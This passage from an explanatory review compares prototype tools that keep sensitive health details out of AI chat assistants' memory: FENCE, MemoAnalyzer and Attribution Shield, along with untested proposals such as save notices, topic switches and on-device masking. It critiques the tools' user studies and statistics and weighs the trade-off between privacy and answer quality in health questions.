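The paper does not report the real figure, which is probably much lower because most false labels are likely to fall on messages that are personal in some other way. A long chat also gives the classifier many chances to make this mistake.

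All four models did much worse on the cases where the researchers disagreed. The researchers disagreed most about traumatic events, for example about whether a severe injury at work counted as one. The test measured only whether a message belonged in a category, not whether the person who wrote it would want it kept out of memory.

### Fifteen people compare FENCE with ordinary deletion

Fifteen people each spent about an hour on a video call trying two versions of a chat app. In the ordinary version, the assistant could remember what they wrote, and they could view and delete its memories. The other version had the same controls plus FENCE. Everyone did the same task in both versions, in varying order, using an invented situation similar to something they had once wanted an assistant to forget.

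In the ordinary version, only three of the 15 participants found the memory page by themselves, although the researchers had told them to assume they did not want the information kept. Seven asked the assistant to forget it, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number and then tested whether it had. The participant said "I don't believe it" when the assistant claimed not to remember the number, which was still visible in the chat.

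| Measure | Median, ordinary version | Median, FENCE | Rated FENCE better / same / worse | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (out of 7) | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 | 0.038 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 | 0.036 |
| Understanding what memory does (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 | 0.028 |
| Mental effort (out of 9, lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 / 6 / 2 | 0.288 |

The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings. Because they ran four tests, they multiplied each p-value by four (a Bonferroni correction) to reduce the risk of chance findings. The differences in usability, trust and understanding were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after correction, but the p-value for mental effort was slightly above 0.05 even before correction. Participants explained that choosing categories and deciding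 when to override them also took some thought.

FENCE's ratings are probably inflated, because the researchers recruited people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something, and these people could easily guess which version was the new design. An hour with one main task also cannot support the paper's claim that protection did not make the assistant less useful to them. Such a loss would appear weeks later, when the assistant lacked a fact that the person needed.

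Participants raised some of these drawbacks themselves. One had chats that had run for months or years and did not want a single remark to exclude a whole chat from memory. The same person wanted the assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic history. The paper adds that someone who wants health details kept out of memory might still want the assistant to know about an allergy. To allow that in FENCE, they would have to let the whole conversation into memory.

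*What should AI forget?* argues that false alarms are acceptable because users can add wrongly excluded information back later. They can do this with a protected conversation, but not with a vanishing one after its countdown ends. Making "protected" the default would fit this argument better, though sensitive chats would then stay visible to anyone who opened the account.

### MemoAnalyzer: showing what memory gives away

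In 2024, when ChatGPT's memory was new, Zhang and colleagues built a browser plug-in called MemoAnalyzer. Most of the people they had interviewed had never opened the memory page, so the plug-in showed the information beside the chat.

After each message, it sends GPT-4o everything the user has written in the current conversation, along with all the saved memories, and asks for as many private inferences as possible. GPT-4o returns each inference with its type, a confidence level and the words that led to it. MemoAnalyzer then displays each one in a colored box. If s is how sensitive that type of information is and c is the model's confidence, both from 0 to 1, the red, green, blue and opacity values are

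(109 + 146s, 172 − 55s, 255 − 138s, c)

The box is light blue for the least sensitive information and red for the most sensitive, and it is fainter when the model's confidence is lower. The sensitivity values come from a survey about types of information, so they do not adapt to what each user considers sensitive.

Clicking a box shows the messages and memories behind the inference, with the key words highlighted, and the user can edit them or delete the memories. This helps with facts that no single entry states. If a user's memory held the entries about stopping drinking in March, free Thursday mornings and recipes without grapefruit, MemoAnalyzer might show one inference about medical treatment and list all three as its sources.

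Thirty-six people from a university campus tried three systems over five days: MemoAnalyzer, a copy of ChatGPT's memory with an ordinary memory page, and a chat without memory into which they pasted earlier text by hand. The researchers had language models infer private facts from what 25 of the participants had left in each system. GPT-4o inferred 22.3% fewer private facts from MemoAnalyzer than from the copy of ChatGPT's memory, and 4.6% fewer than from the chat without memory. These figures imply that the chat without memory yielded about 19% fewer private facts than the copy, so something like a temporary chat would have provided most of the benefit.

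The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper states. It reports a p-value below 0.01 for the difference between the three systems with GPT-4o, but its F statistic of 4.35 (with 2 and 48 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.018. It reports a p-value below 0.05 with the smallest model, but the F statistic of 2.67 corresponds to about 0.08, which is not significant.

Participants spent an average of 30 seconds managing their privacy with MemoAnalyzer, compared with 24 seconds with the ordinary memory page, and 29 of the 36 said the notices made them more aware of what they were revealing. But the researchers had asked participants to disguise their details, and the most common subjects were education and work. The study therefore gives little idea of how someone would react to a red box suggesting that they are pregnant or depressed. A wrong guess could upset them, and people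 near the screen could learn about a real pregnancy or depression.

### Attribution Shield and the figure of 94%

Attribution Shield, a tool built by Dash and colleagues, checks a question before the user sends it. It predicts what ChatGPT would save and suggests a wording that reveals less. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" ChatGPT could answer both in much the same way, but the second does not state that the user smokes cannabis.

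The tool uses open models to predict what ChatGPT will save to memory. The researchers either trained a model on about 87 examples or gave it ten examples in the prompt. Each prediction takes less than half a second. Two of the researchers compared the predicted entries with those ChatGPT had saved, and rated 78% of the trained model's predictions and 84% of those from the model given ten examples as highly similar. A warning based on these predictions would therefore usually be about right.

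According to the paper's introduction, over 94% of the reworded questions "prevent attribution" to the user. This figure comes from a test of about 36 questions, in which the researchers showed GPT-4o each original beside its reworded version and asked which better preserved privacy. GPT-4o chose the reworded version in 94.4% of cases (34 of 36) when the trained model had written it, and every time when the other model had. With so few questions, the true rate for the trained model could plausibly be from 82% to 98%.

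A bigger problem is that this test only compared wordings, so a reworded question passed if it revealed less than the original, even if that was still a lot. The researchers did not send the reworded questions to ChatGPT with memory on and check what it saved. ChatGPT could still infer "User wants to quit cannabis" from a reworded question and save it, just as it had inferred that a user liked Nirvana.

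### What rewording could cost in a health question

Rewording is safest when personal details don't affect the answer, but in health they often do. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations from four countries, points out that the same advice can be safe for one user and dangerous for another.

In one question given to Attribution Shield, a woman stated her age and weight category and described excessive hunger, frequent urination, burning feet and a high result on the A1C blood test, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. One reworded version kept the symptoms and the test result. The trained model's version asked whether a user could have diabetes based on "their personal data and symptoms", without giving any. An assistant could only answer that in general terms or ask for the details the tool had removed.

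Dash and colleagues checked whether rewording made the answers less useful. Two of them judged that it preserved usefulness for 87% of the trained model's versions and 91% of the other model's. They also measured how similar the answers were in meaning. However, two answers with nearly the same meaning can still differ in a warning that a particular person needed, and the paper gives no separate result for health questions.

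*Safe for Whom?* (2025) rated the safety of Claude Sonnet 4's health and financial advice in light of each user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4 out of 7 as their prompts included more of those circumstances. A tool that removed such details could undo that improvement.

The user could reject a bad rewording only if they recognized that it had dropped something important. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies with 163 people asking about their own health. The researchers concluded that an assistant often has to draw out details that people do not volunteer or know to share. Participants valued follow-up questions even when these delayed the answer. If people don't know which details matter, they will have trouble checking a rewording.

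*Need to Know* (2026) describes a more suitable test for tools like Attribution Shield. The test marks the details in medical exam questions that decide the diagnosis, then adds personal details with no clinical importance. A good rewriting tool should remove the added details and keep the marked ones. Attribution Shield has no published result on this kind of test.

### Notices, switches and masking that nobody has tested

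Zaman and Hoque propose several safeguards at the end of their audit of ChatGPT's memory, but they built none of them. The simplest is a notice that shows the user each fact when ChatGPT saves it, such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit it. In March, a notice like this would have shown Ruth that the assistant had recorded an anxiety disorder she never mentioned.

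Jarin and colleagues suggest that notices should also explain why the assistant is storing the information and for how long, and that the assistant should ask for consent before storing riskier categories. If the user is too distressed to respond, asking for consent is safer than offering an undo button, because the information is stored only if the user agrees.

Zaman and Hoque also want separate memory switches for different subjects, so that a user could block health details and still let the assistant remember their writing style. This would be more precise than Claude's single setting for all sensitive topics, but a health switch would still treat panic attacks and allergies alike.

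Their third proposal is a small model on the user's device that checks each message before it is sent. It could replace sensitive details with placeholders, ask the user first, or attach a "Do Not Store" flag. Masking a clinic's name would rarely affect the answer, but masking a medical condition would make it impossible to tell whether a medicine is safe with it. A flag would leave the question intact, but it would work only if the company obeyed it.

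*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a prototype that interrupts users with a panel before they send a message containing a name, an email or home address, a phone number, a social security number or a date of birth. It does not check for health details, which are harder to recognize because they have no fixed format.

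The last proposal is to run the whole health conversation locally, using a model on the user's device, so that no company receives it. One disabled adult interviewed by Taheri and colleagues wanted the same thing, "on device only". But the user would then depend on a smaller model for medical questions, and small models are often less accurate.

### Who has to act, and who still has the text

The table compares the three prototypes with the main untested proposals.

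| Design | What the user has to do, and when | Cost of a missed detection | Cost of a false alarm | Does the provider receive the original text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FENCE | Choose categories once, during setup | The conversation can enter memory without the user realizing | A useful chat stays out of memory and disappears after 24 hours | Yes |
| MemoAnalyzer | Read the boxes and edit the sources, after each message | The memory stays and the user sees no warning | A wrong and possibly upsetting guess | Yes, and GPT-4o receives it again for analysis |
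| Attribution Shield | Accept or reject a rewording, before sending | The original question goes out unchanged | A vaguer answer for no benefit | No, if the user accepts the rewording |
| Notice with undo | Read the notice and respond, just after saving | The fact enters memory without a notice | An unnecessary interruption | Yes |
| Health-only switch | Choose once, in settings | A health fact enters memory | The assistant forgets something harmless | Yes |
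| Masking on the device | Little, if masking is automatic | The detail reaches the provider | The answer lacks a detail it needed | Only with the masked details removed |

FENCE requires the least effort from someone in Ruth's state, because she would have made her choices on an ordinary day. Attribution Shield requires the most, since she would have to compare two versions of her question late at night before getting any help. With MemoAnalyzer and the undo notice, she would do the work after getting the answer, when she might be calmer or might already have closed the app.

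The choice also depends on what a person is worried about. If Ruth mainly worries that advice in September will reflect her worst week, FENCE protects her better than rewording, because the assistant can use everything she writes in March without remembering it. FENCE would not help if she feared a data breach or a court order, since the provider would still have received her message. Rewording and masking reduce what the provider receives, but they may make the medical answer worse.

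The Attribution Shield models ran on the researchers' own servers and were larger than the one in FENCE. If a company offered the tool as an online service, that company would receive the original question instead. Users would get the full privacy benefit only if they ran the models themselves.

The longest of these trials lasted five days, but Ruth's problem took six months to appear. To find out whether any of these designs would have prevented it, researchers would have to spend at least six months following people who share real health details, and check the assistant's answers to questions unrelated to health.
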